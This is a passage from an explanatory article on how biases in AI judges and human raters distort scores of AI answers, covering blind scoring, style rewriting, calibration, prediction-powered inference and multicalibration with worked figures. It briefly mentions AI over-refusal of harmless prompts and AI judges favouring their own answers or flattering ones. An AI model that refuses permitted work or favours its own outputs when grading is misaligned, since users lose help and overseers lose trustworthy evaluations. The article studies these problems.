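break-even weight on conduct = lead in accuracy / (lead in accuracy + lead in conduct)

The break-even weight in the two-term example was a quarter, so a buyer only needs to decide whether conduct deserves more or less than a quarter of the total. For medical advice, a minimum standard of accuracy may work better than any weighted sum, because a sum lets good conduct make up for dangerous errors, though someone still has to set the minimum.

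Developers usually have to set the weights before training, because the training algorithms described earlier need one number for each answer. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) takes a plain average of a helpfulness score from a reward model and a refusal score from GPT-5-mini. The two scores have equal influence only if they vary by similar amounts. If helpfulness ranged over ten points and refusal over one, helpfulness would almost entirely determine how answers ranked. The worst grade on the refusal scale covers both refusing related safe requests and scolding the user, so a score meant to measure only compliance also includes some judgement of tone.

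## Does blind scoring reduce the effect?

Blind scoring of an AI's answers hides information from the grader that should not affect the score. This can be who produced an answer, the manner of the answer, or its scores on other criteria. Hiding each one removes a different influence, so what to hide depends on what is distorting the scores.

Hiding a pupil's name keeps the grader from connecting the work to the pupil's classroom behaviour or, as in the Malouff experiments, to an earlier presentation. An AI's manner is in the text of the answer, so the grader still sees its length, headings and confident tone when the model's name is removed. Style affects votes on Arena even though voters don't know which models they are comparing.

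### Hiding who produced the answer

A grader who knows where a piece of work comes from may rely on reputation. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. They gave an AI model descriptions of two business models, added a sentence naming a backer, and asked it to choose, from an investor's viewpoint, the one more likely to succeed. The backer was the well-known technology investor Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, or Saeid Kazemi, a co-author of the paper whose name served as the unknown one.

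The AI made the choice 20 times with each name. Thiel's and Musk's names produced almost the same results, which differed from the results with Kazemi's name by 12 to 13 percentage points. The famous names helped the option they were attached to, even though the descriptions stayed the same.

The experiment used a single pair of descriptions, so repeating the choice 20 times shows how consistently the AI reacted to that pair, but not how it would react to others. The effect was also no larger than that of some changes in wording. When Camuffo and colleagues restructured the question while keeping its meaning, the results differed from those with other phrasings by 8 to 28 points. Assigning the AI a different role changed the results by up to 85 points.

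Part of the shift might be reasonable, since a rich backer with good contacts can make a business more likely to succeed. Asking which description was better written would be a cleaner test, because a backer doesn't affect the quality of the writing. The study also compared famous names with unknown ones. To measure the effect of blinding, researchers would need to compare both with a request that names nobody.

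Hiding names is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort. Deleting a label may not be enough, since some answers in *GDPval* revealed who wrote them. A program can remove names from the text, but it can't remove an author's habits of style.

### Rewriting answers into a common manner

Style normalisation tries to hide the manner by rewriting every answer in one common style before grading. In the two-term example, model B led the more accurate model A by 74 to 68 because of its better conduct. If rewriting gives both a conduct score of 65 and leaves their accuracy unchanged, A leads by the same margin:

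A: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 65 = 74

B: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 65 = 68

Style control is meant to remove the effect of style after grading. Normalisation rewrites the answers before grading, so it needs no estimate of that effect, but the rewriter must leave the content unchanged.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested normalisation on self-preference, the tendency of an AI judge to favour its own answers. Their judges saw two answers without names, so any self-preference had to come from the text. A judge may also choose its own answers because they are better, so the researchers compared its verdicts with those of a reference panel of three other AI models:

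self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − panel's win rate for those answers

In one contest, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers 52.3% of the time and the panel chose them 54.5%, so by this measure the model had no bias in its own favour. In a check on 100 pairs of answers, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

The researchers then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both sets of answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test so it would not judge its own rewrites.

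| Judge | Common style | Self-preference before (points) | Self-preference after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Rewriting reduced the bias by about 30% to 60% but never removed it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may account for some of the remaining bias.

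Their measure can also count poor judgement as self-preference. Suppose the panel picks a small model's answers over a larger model's 30% of the time. If the small model chose at random, it would pick its own answers 50% of the time, and the measure would show a self-preference of 20 points where there was none. Some of the 18.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B may come from poor judgement, because it is a small model without the usual training to follow instructions. Rewriting could then lower the figure simply by making the two sets of answers more equal in quality, which would bring the panel's verdicts closer to 50%.

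The two large judges had little bias to remove, only 2 to 3 points. These models date from 2024, and the study included none of the current leading models. Someone who uses a strong judge should therefore measure its self-preference before paying for rewrites.

### How rewriting can change the content

A rewriter can correct a mistake, introduce one or drop a condition that made a statement true. Silent corrections would help the weaker model more, because it has more mistakes to correct. If model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B answers 70%, a rewriter who fixes one in five wrong answers raises their scores to 84% and 76%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, though neither model has improved.

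Hedges are especially easy to lose, because a rewriter aiming for a uniformly confident tone may delete a "probably" that was part of the claim. Shortening an answer is similarly difficult, because the rewriter has to decide which details are padding.

Chen and colleagues checked for changes in content with a text-representation model, which converts each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They plotted one model's answers before and after rewriting, and the two sets largely overlapped. Such a plot can show that the rewritten answers cover the same subjects as the originals, but it is unlikely to reveal a single wrong word, such as "entanglement" in place of "superposition" in the Schrödinger's cat example, because the rest of the sentence is the same.

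A more sensitive check would use answers with planted errors, like those that Wu and Aji wrote. After the rewriter had revised each answer, a person would count the planted errors that remained and any new ones. These counts would show whether the rewriter does more harm than the style bias it is meant to remove.

Normalising formatting is safer than normalising tone because it doesn't need an AI rewriter, but some layout carries meaning. Python code can stop working if it loses its indentation, and a table without columns may no longer show which number belongs to which label.

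Soumik recommends either normalising the formatting before an AI judge sees it or telling the judge to ignore it. He bases this on the size of the markdown preference he found. His nine strategies for reducing bias did not include normalisation, so his study can't show how much it would help.

### Misgraded mathematics that rewriting did not fix

Rewriting an answer helps only if the answer's manner caused the grading error. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four AI judges mark 224 high-school pupils' solutions to 14 exam problems. The judges received a reference solution with a marking scheme for each step, and the study measured their marks against those of human experts.

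Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by at least two marks on 28.7% of the pupils' solutions and on 12.8% of 224 AI-written solutions to the same problems. A second person marked 50 of the pupils' solutions, and every mark differed from the first person's by less than two, so the problems were clear enough for people to mark consistently.

Pupils write less neatly than AI models, so their presentation might have caused the judge's errors. To test this, Mao and colleagues took 72 solutions that the judge had mismarked by at least two marks and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning the same. The judge was still off by at least two marks on 64 of the 72 (88.9%), and gave exactly the right mark to only two. Some of the eight that improved might have done so on a second marking even without the rewriting, because the researchers had selected solutions with large marking errors.

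Presentation was therefore not the main cause. Mao and colleagues also classified the reasons for 64 large errors by Gemini 3 Pro:

- In 26 cases, the judge was at odds with the human markers over how serious an error was, often giving partial credit that the marking scheme did not allow.
- In 20 cases, it overlooked gaps in the logic.
- In 18 cases, skipped steps or unusual formatting had confused it.

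Only the last group involves presentation, and rewriting cannot supply a skipped step without changing the solution.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the judges gave wrong marks because the pupils' reasoning was unfamiliar to them. They used a smaller language model to measure how predictable each faulty step was, taking the highest probability it gave to any token in the next step. The average was 0.11 for the pupils' errors and 0.33 for errors in the AI-written solutions. Rewriting the pupils' steps in a standard format made them less predictable, lowering their score to 0.06. These results fit the proposed explanation but don't establish it.

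The judges were marking people's work, so the result may not apply to answers written by AI models. It does separate two easily confused problems. Normalisation can fix wrong marks caused by untidy writing, but not those given because the judge cannot follow the argument.

### Telling the judge how to decide

Changing the judge's instructions takes less work than rewriting the answers, but it doesn't blind the judge, which still sees the original style. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, judges instructed to use a different criterion still favoured assertive and flattering answers.

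Soumik compared a minimal prompt, which asked for a verdict with reasons, with several others. One of these required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so reasons that come after a verdict cannot influence it. A third, combined prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. The judge answered the combined prompt twice, once with the answers in each order, and Soumik recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted.

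His style-bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, on pairs with the same content. A score of 0.76 could mean the judge chose markdown 88% of the time and prose 12%, or chose markdown 76% of the time and called the rest ties. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so the table also includes LLMBar results.

| Judge and prompt | Style bias | Preference for the longer answer | Correct on LLMBar | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
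|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | +0.76 | +0.40 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning first | +0.60 | +0.40 | 83.5% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, combined | +0.74 | +0.32 | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, minimal | +0.68 | −0.12 | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning first | +0.49 | +0.06 | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined | +0.73 | +0.14 | 78.0% | 69.5% |

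Reasoning before the verdict reduced the style bias of both judges, but most of it remained. Without ties, Gemini's drop from 0.76 to 0.60 means 8 verdicts in 100 switched from markdown to prose. Based on their choices, the two people in Soumik's small comparison would score 0.14.

Reasoning first did not reduce the preference for length. GPT-4o was close to neutral between padded and shorter answers (−0.04), but favoured the padded ones (+0.26) when it had to reason first. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. He found no strategy that reduced the preference for length across all the judges.

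On LLMBar, reasoning first helped Claude most, raising its accuracy by 13 percentage points. GPT-4o and Llama gained 3 and 4 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve. Claude agreed most with people on MT-Bench when given the combined prompt, even though its style bias was slightly higher than with the minimal prompt. A developer who chose a prompt by agreement with human preferences would therefore have kept the bias.

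The combined prompt also did badly for some judges on LLMBar, where Llama's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.5%. One reason is that conflicting verdicts count as a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar because every pair has a better answer. The rule makes more sense for ordinary conversations, where two answers can be equally good.

More careful instructions did not help with the pupils' mathematics either. The share of large errors rose from 28.7% to 34.8% when Mao and colleagues told the judge to verify the solution before scoring it, to 33.9% when they told it to follow the pupil's own reasoning, and to 31.2% when they had several AI agents vote. With 224 solutions, differences of this size could be due to chance.

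Requiring judges to give reasons before a verdict is still a sensible default for pairwise judging, since it needs only one request and did not lower LLMBar accuracy for any of the five judges Soumik tested. It partly corrects formatting bias but does not correct a preference for length.

### Hiding the scores on other criteria

When a judge model scores several criteria in one reply, it generates each score from text that includes the earlier scores, so a high mark for grammar can raise the mark for argument. Scoring one criterion per request prevents this, because the model's input doesn't include its marks for the other criteria.

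Requesting each score separately hides the other scores from the grader, but every request still contains the whole answer, so a confident tone can influence each score independently. Separate requests should therefore weaken the halo effect without removing it, as they did in Sunkavalli's test, where the median fell from .31 to .16.

That test used 125 of the Brazilian essays, and the halo fell for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli added the test after his planned study and calls it exploratory. A lower halo does not necessarily mean more accurate scores, because a judge that marked every criterion at random would have no halo. To show that separate requests improve the marks, a study would have to compare those marks with trusted ones for each criterion.

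*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* offers indirect evidence on accuracy. In its September 2026 tests, three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) applied rubrics to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already labelled. The judges first scored one criterion per request, then eight days later scored a whole rubric per request.

The paper mainly compares these judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One of these, Jev, can serve as a fixed baseline because its verdicts were the same in both sets of comparisons. The AI judges were significantly more accurate than Jev in 4 of 27 comparisons when they scored criteria separately, and in 3 of 27 when they read the whole rubric. Against a second decision model, the Decider, the figures were 5 and 6. If separate scoring had made the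 judges much more accurate, they should have beaten both decision models clearly more often than when they read the whole rubric.

Separate scoring also did little to reduce shared mistakes. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the AI judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts when they scored criteria separately and in 96.8% when they read the whole rubric. Other scores in the same reply can't explain those errors, since the judges still made them when they couldn't see any other scores.

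A modest improvement might not show up in these counts, and the study was not designed to measure halo. The developers may also have updated their models during the eight days, because the requests did not specify a fixed version. The paper's main conclusions were the same in both modes, so there is no sign that separate scoring makes a large difference to accuracy.

Separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric requests for Luna and Gemini. For DeepSeek they cost 1.2 times as much, but the service that relayed the requests charged different mark-ups in the two runs. At DeepSeek's list prices, the ratio would have been about 1.5.

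Scoring each criterion separately can penalise the same flaw twice when criteria overlap. If an essay has one confused paragraph, a judge that sees only "clarity" and a judge that sees only "organisation" may both deduct marks for it. A judge that sees the whole rubric can recognise the overlap and deduct marks once. Separate scoring therefore suits rubrics whose criteria are clearly distinct.

### Choosing what to hide

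Suppose a developer compares ten models on 500 questions. An AI judge compares the answers from each pair of models on every question, once in each order. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the test needs 45 × 500 × 2 = 45,000 requests. The table shows how many extra requests each kind of blinding needs, assuming five criteria for the last one.

| Suspected influence | What to hide | Extra requests | Main risk |
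|---|---|---|---|
| The author's reputation | Names and labels | 0 | Style may still identify the author |
| Headings and bold type | Markdown, removed by a program | 0 | Tables and code may lose their meaning |
| Tone or wordiness | The original wording, by AI rewriting | 5,000 | The rewriter may change claims |
| Halo between criteria | Scores on the other criteria | 180,000 | Overlapping criteria may penalise one fault twice |

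Rewriting adds relatively few requests here because the developer rewrites each of the 5,000 answers once and then uses the rewrite in many comparisons. If the judge instead rated each answer once on a fixed scale, rewriting would double the number of requests. Checking that the rewrites preserve the content costs more than producing them. The figure of 180,000 extra requests for separate criteria overstates the added cost, since splitting up the rubric less than doubled the cost in the September comparison.

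A small trial can show whether normalisation is worth doing. The developer rewrites a few hundred answers in a uniform style, checks that their content is unchanged, and has the judge grade both versions. If the models' scores hardly change relative to one another, style was not distorting the ranking by much. If they do change, the developer can use the content checks to tell whether the cause was the style or a change in the content.

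Normalisation also removes qualities that some scores are supposed to include, such as the clear layout of a tutoring assistant's explanation. A developer who wants to score both mathematics and teaching can have one judge score the mathematics in the rewritten answer and another score the teaching in the original. The two judgements should be made in separate requests, because a judge that has seen the original can't grade the rewritten answer blind.

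## Does calibration against known answers reduce the effect?

Calibration compares a grader's marks with trusted ones on a sample of answers, then uses the differences to correct the grader's other marks. It works well when the grader is uniformly harsh or lenient. A preference for conduct is harder to remove, because the correction requires a sample that shows how the grader's errors vary with conduct, and trusted marks that are free of the same preference.

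### Calibrating people

Exam boards can calibrate examiners before and during marking. In shared marking, every examiner marks the same sample scripts, so a difference between two examiners' averages can't come from the scripts. In training, examiners compare their marks with agreed ones, discuss the disagreements and mark more samples. During live marking, supervisors can mix in scripts that already have an agreed mark and retrain anyone whose marks drift from the agreed ones.

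Trained raters can agree closely on how severe to be. On each of the four sets of English essays in Sunkavalli's audit, the average marks of the two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the mark range, while those of the 11 AI judges spanned 15 to 33%. Eleven graders will spread further than two, but the AI judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much by standard deviation.

The two raters agreed less on single essays. On three of the sets, the typical (root mean square) difference between their marks was 11 to 16% of the range. The collection has no untrained raters for comparison, so it can't show how much of the agreement on severity came from training.

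People who rate AI answers also take tests, but these may measure attention more than judgement. In one of the studies described earlier, the crowdworkers had passed a qualifying test, yet fewer than half of the errors they marked were real. A check aimed at conduct would hide both plainly written and polished wrong answers among the ordinary ones. If a rater accepted 20% of the plain wrong answers and 50% of the polished ones, that would suggest the rater was swayed by polish, but being sure takes many hidden items. With 20 of each kind, the margin of error on the 30-point difference is about 28 points, and with 100 of each it is about 13.

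### Correcting the severity of AI judges

Sunkavalli tested calibration on the 977 Brazilian practice essays, which are marked out of 1,000. He drew up to 100 essays at random, compared each judge's scores on them with the human scores, and used the comparison to correct the judge's scores on 400 others. The simplest correction, a mean offset, adds the average gap to every score. Linear equating also stretches or compresses the scores until they spread as widely as the human ones. Equipercentile equating matches the whole distribution by converting each percentile of the judge's scores to the same percentile of the human scores, so the judge's median becomes the human median.

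In the table, the typical error is an average over all 12 judges. The last two columns show results for Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, with a pass mark of 600.

| Correction, using 100 essays | Typical error (points) | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

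A few essays were enough for most of the gain. A mean offset based on 10 essays reduced the typical error to 167 points, and one based on 30 reduced it to 162. The difference between the mean offset and linear equating is too small to be sure of. Equipercentile equating did worse because it is flexible enough to fit the quirks of the 100 essays.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) reports a similar trade-off with a simulated judge. With 100 labelled answers, a straight-line correction was about as accurate as a neural network on single answers and reproduced the distribution of scores better. With 1,500, the neural network was better on every measure. The straight-line correction is therefore the better choice when the budget for labels is small.

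No correction came close to removing the error, because severity was only part of it. For any judge,

(typical error)² = (average gap)² + (remaining error)²

A mean offset removes the first term and leaves the second. Applied to the judges' errors on all 977 essays, the formula gives:

| Judge | Average gap | Typical error | Error left without the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 183 | about 180 |
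| Nova Lite | −148 | 216 | about 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 243 | about 153 |

Before calibration, the Llama model looks the most accurate of the three judges and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least, but calibration reverses the order. A buyer who rejects a judge for being harsh may reject the one that would be most accurate after calibration.

Even after the offset, 26% of the essays were on the wrong side of Nova Lite's pass mark, down from 57%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of his judges should make pass-or-fail decisions without human help. Some of the remaining errors may be in the human scores, since each essay had only one set of marks, from a website where students submit practice essays. These tests, like his test of separate requests, were exploratory.

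Averaging a judge's scores from several markings of the same essay doesn't replace calibration, because every marking has the same severity. A correction also isn't safe to reuse on another task. When the judges gave one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity on the same essays changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A school that changes its marking scheme should calibrate again.

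### When a judge changes version

Updating an AI judge can undo its calibration. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, including the two Claude Sonnet versions that differed by 133 points.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
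| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They followed no pattern. One update to Claude Sonnet made it more lenient, and the next made it much harsher. Sunkavalli reached every judge through a single online service, so part of any change could have come from the service's software rather than the model.

A small fixed set of essays can reveal a shift in scoring between the old and new versions of a grader. Both versions score the essays, and a paired test checks whether the average difference between their scores is zero. Because each essay is compared with itself, differences in quality between essays cancel out. With 20 essays, the test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time.

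The fifth shift, of 19 points, was too small to detect reliably with 20 essays. About 100 were needed. The change from one version to the next varied between essays, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair of versions. Even at 47, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 47 / √20 = 10.5 points, and a shift of 19 is less than twice that.

Checking whether the new version still agrees with human scores is a less efficient test. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point shift only 77% of the time, and it doesn't show the direction or size of the shift, which you need to correct for it.

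After detecting a shift, a school can calibrate the new version separately. Calibrating both Claude Sonnet versions on 100 essays reduced the false decline from 133 points to 0.1 on average, and a single calibration would usually be within 13 points of the truth. Keeping the old version's scores on the fixed essays is also wise, because that version may become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did during Sunkavalli's study.

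### Correcting a pass rate

Correcting a judge's severity leaves its ranking of models unchanged, so dealing with a preference for conduct takes more information about the judge's mistakes.

Suppose a judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. A model's pass rate then has two parts, the correct answers that pass and the wrong answers that slip through:

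observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the first standard correction:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening, where an imperfect test also makes two kinds of mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. In one of its examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge would pass 54% of the answers from a model that is right 40% of the time, and 84% of the answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. It overstates the accuracy of any model that is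 right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of any model above that. The formula converts the two pass rates back to 40% and 90%.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity aren't known in advance, so people estimate them by labeling a sample of answers and comparing the judge's verdicts with their own. Lee and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena votes for six early chat models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the human votes as the truth. Calibrating on a tenth of the votes brought the average error in the win rates close to zero for all six models, but the estimates were imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

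### Subtracting the judge's average error

The second standard correction, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the two error rates. It subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample from the judge's result on all the answers:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers − average of (judge's verdict − human label)

Suppose a judge passes 74% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 of them, the judge passes 72% and people pass 58%, so the judge's pass rate is 14 points too high. Subtracting those 14 points from 74% gives an estimated pass rate of 60% for all 10,000 answers.

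A refinement of prediction-powered inference gives the judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1. If the verdicts predict the human labels poorly, the weight falls towards 0, where the estimate relies on the labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, even without this refinement, prediction-powered inference has less random error than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples.

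The older Rogan–Gladen formula has an advantage when the labelled answers are easier or harder than the rest. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 66% of the answers from a model that is right 60% of the time. If only 30% of the labelled answers are correct, the judge passes 48% of those, so it overstates accuracy on the sample by 18 points. Prediction-powered inference then gives 66 − 18 = 48%, which is 12 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 60%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many of the answers are correct, though they can depend on how the answers are written.

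### Two equally accurate models with different styles

Suppose a plain model and a polished one are both right 60% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of each model's correct answers. It fails 70% of the plain model's wrong answers but only 50% of the polished model's, because a confident tone and tidy layout hide the mistakes. The raw pass rates are

plain: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66%

polished: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 74%

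The 8-point gap comes entirely from style. Suppose a developer labels answers from both models and pools them to estimate a single specificity. Both models have the same number of wrong answers, so the pooled specificity is 0.6, halfway between the models' separate values of 0.7 and 0.5. The table shows the result of each correction with pooled and separate estimates.

| Method | Plain model | Polished model | Gap |
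|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66% | 74% | 8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula, pooled | 52% | 68% | 16 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, pooled | 56% | 64% | 8 points |
| Either method, separate for each model | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The pooled Rogan–Gladen formula doubles the false gap because it divides every difference between pass rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.5 here. This is right when the judge treats both models alike, because an imperfect judge shrinks real differences, but the formula also enlarges differences that come from style.

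Pooled prediction-powered inference subtracts the average error of 10 points from both models' scores, so the gap between them stays the same. A larger pool of labels would narrow the confidence intervals but would not correct the estimates.

Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model removes the gap. Another option is to estimate them for each style of answer, such as short and long, and combine the results. This helps when each model writes in several styles, and the estimates can be reused for a new model. It works only if the judge errs equally often on two models' answers of the same length. Unlike style control, this method uses labels to measure how often long answers are wrong.

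### Claims that a correction is unbiased

Some papers on these methods make claims that seem to rule out such a result. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) calls the method "provably unbiased regardless of the LLM judge's error profile". Lee and colleagues say their estimator stays unbiased even when the labelled answers differ from the tested ones.

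Both claims depend on conditions that the papers state elsewhere. Divekar says in the limitations section that the labelled sample must come from the same distribution as the rest of the data. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the tested ones. They acknowledge in an appendix that length or style might break this assumption, and suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers.

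The pooled example meets Divekar's condition if we treat the two models' answers as one dataset. The combined accuracy is 60%, and both pooled methods estimate it correctly, since 52 and 68 average to 60, as do 56 and 64. The estimate is unbiased for the pool but wrong for each model. When a corrected score is reported as unbiased, it therefore matters whether the labels came from the answers of the model being scored.

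The methods can still be very useful when the labels fit the purpose. Divekar describes an AI judge that couldn't tell apart three versions of a shopping search engine because it rated them all too generously. Correcting its scores with 100 human labels produced a ranking that a test with real customers confirmed. The method's developer reported this success, and it is a single case rather than a general test.

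### Labels from each condition

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example in which scoring conduct hides a real improvement. A student adds instructions for plain writing to an AI system that gives feedback on practice job interviews. Because the data are simulated, we know that the new instructions improve the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25. But they also make it shorter, and the judge rewards length.

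Across 60 practice sessions, the judge scores the new feedback 0.08 points lower than the old, which looks like a tie. The student then labels 15 sessions under both the old and the new instructions without knowing which is which. After prediction-powered inference with these labels, the new feedback scores 1.43 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The student didn't need to suspect that length was the problem, because the labels from each condition measured the judge's error whatever its cause.

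Before the correction, the judge had looked trustworthy, with an agreement of 0.83 with the student's labels on a scale where 1 is perfect. Arawjo's wider simulations suggest that high agreement gives little protection against false findings. On five-point ratings, a biased judge was most likely to produce a statistically significant difference where none existed when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9. This is likely because a judge with little random error shows its bias very consistently, so even a small false difference becomes significant.

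Using separate labels for each model requires more labeling. The table below shows the standard error of each estimate for the plain and polished models, calculated from the formulas of Chen, Lu and their co-authors. The calculations assume 200 random labels for each model and a very large number of answers scored by the judge.

| Method | Plain model | Polished model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
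| Rogan–Gladen formula | 4.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.0 points | 3.5 points |
| The same with the best weight | 2.7 points | 3.1 points |

The Rogan–Gladen formula is less precise here than using the human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the formula can be more precise. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

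Prediction-powered inference helps more, but the saving is modest for a judge like this one. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that the combination is worth:

effective labels = *n* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of labelled answers, *N* is the total number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between the judge and the human labels. If 50 of 1,000 answers are labelled, a judge with ρ² = 0.4 makes those labels as informative as about 81 labels alone, and a judge with ρ² = 0.2 makes them as informative as about 62. In the example, ρ² is 0.38 for the plain model and 0.20 for the polished one, so the judge helps less with the polished model, whose style skews its scores.

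Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition, chosen at random, and warns against using the same labels to adjust the judge's instructions. A judge tuned to the labelled answers will make fewer mistakes on them than on the rest, so the correction will be too small.

### Multicalibration

Developers can't always list the styles that mislead a judge, and dividing the labels among many styles leaves few for each. Multicalibration corrects for many overlapping groups at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to AI judges that choose between two answers and state how confident they are.

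A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it is 70% confident that people prefer the first of two answers, they should prefer it 70% of the time. A judge can be calibrated on average and still be biased. Suppose the first answer is longer in half of these cases, where people prefer it 60% of the time, and shorter in the other half, where they prefer it 80% of the time. The average is 70%, but the judge overrates the longer answer in both halves. Multicalibration requires confidence to match within each group, so it would change the judge's confidence to 60% when the first answer is longer and 80% when it is shorter.

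In simplified form, for every group and every band of confidence,

| average of (human choice − judge's confidence) | ≤ a small tolerance

where the human choice is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. The full definition allows more error in small groups, where chance has more influence.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CallM, a system that corrects the judge's confidence after the verdict. It represents each of the two answers as a list of numbers and takes the difference between the lists. Without needing predefined groups, a program then searches the labelled comparisons for regions where the judge is consistently too confident or not confident enough, and adjusts the judge's confidence there.

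The experiments used Meta's open model Muse Glimmer to judge five collections of labelled comparisons. They measured the largest calibration error in groups defined by answer order, by which answer was longer, and by whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. The table gives the median reduction in that error relative to the judge's original confidence.

| Groups defined by | CallM | Best of the other methods |
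|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 64% | 36% |
| Length | 60% | 22% |
| Model family | 46% | 31% |

When the program also received the order, length and family of the answers as named groups, the error for length fell by another 32% on average. A developer who already suspects a bias should therefore name it to the program and let the program search for others.

Correcting the confidence also changed some verdicts, and agreement with the human choices rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. The gain depended on the number of labels. On a collection of 73,900 safety comparisons, agreement rose from 63% to 69%. On the smallest collection, with 709 comparisons, CallM only matched the best of the other methods. CallM needs far more labels than the 30 to 100 that are enough to correct a judge's severity.

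CallM can correct only errors that show up in the numbers representing the answers. If a single wrong word doesn't change those numbers, CallM can't learn that the judge overlooks this kind of mistake. Its guarantees are also weaker for rare groups. For example, the labels may include almost no answers in a style that only one new model uses.

### Labels from people who share the bias

Everything so far treats the human labels as correct. In the CallM experiments, the labels mostly record which answer people preferred, so "length bias" means that the judge rates long answers higher or lower than people do. If people favour long answers regardless of accuracy, a perfectly calibrated judge will favour them to the same degree. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* acknowledges that the method inherits the limitations of its labels.

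Both of the simpler corrections have the same weakness. If the people who label answers pass some wrong ones,

corrected score = true accuracy + error in the human labels

and the second term doesn't shrink as the number of labels grows.

In a study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, which suggests roughly how large that term can be. The table shows the accuracy a judge would report if calibrated to each set of labels.

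| Source of the labels | Assertive answers without errors | Cautious answers without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 97.8% | 92.9% |
| Researchers | 75.4% | 87.5% |

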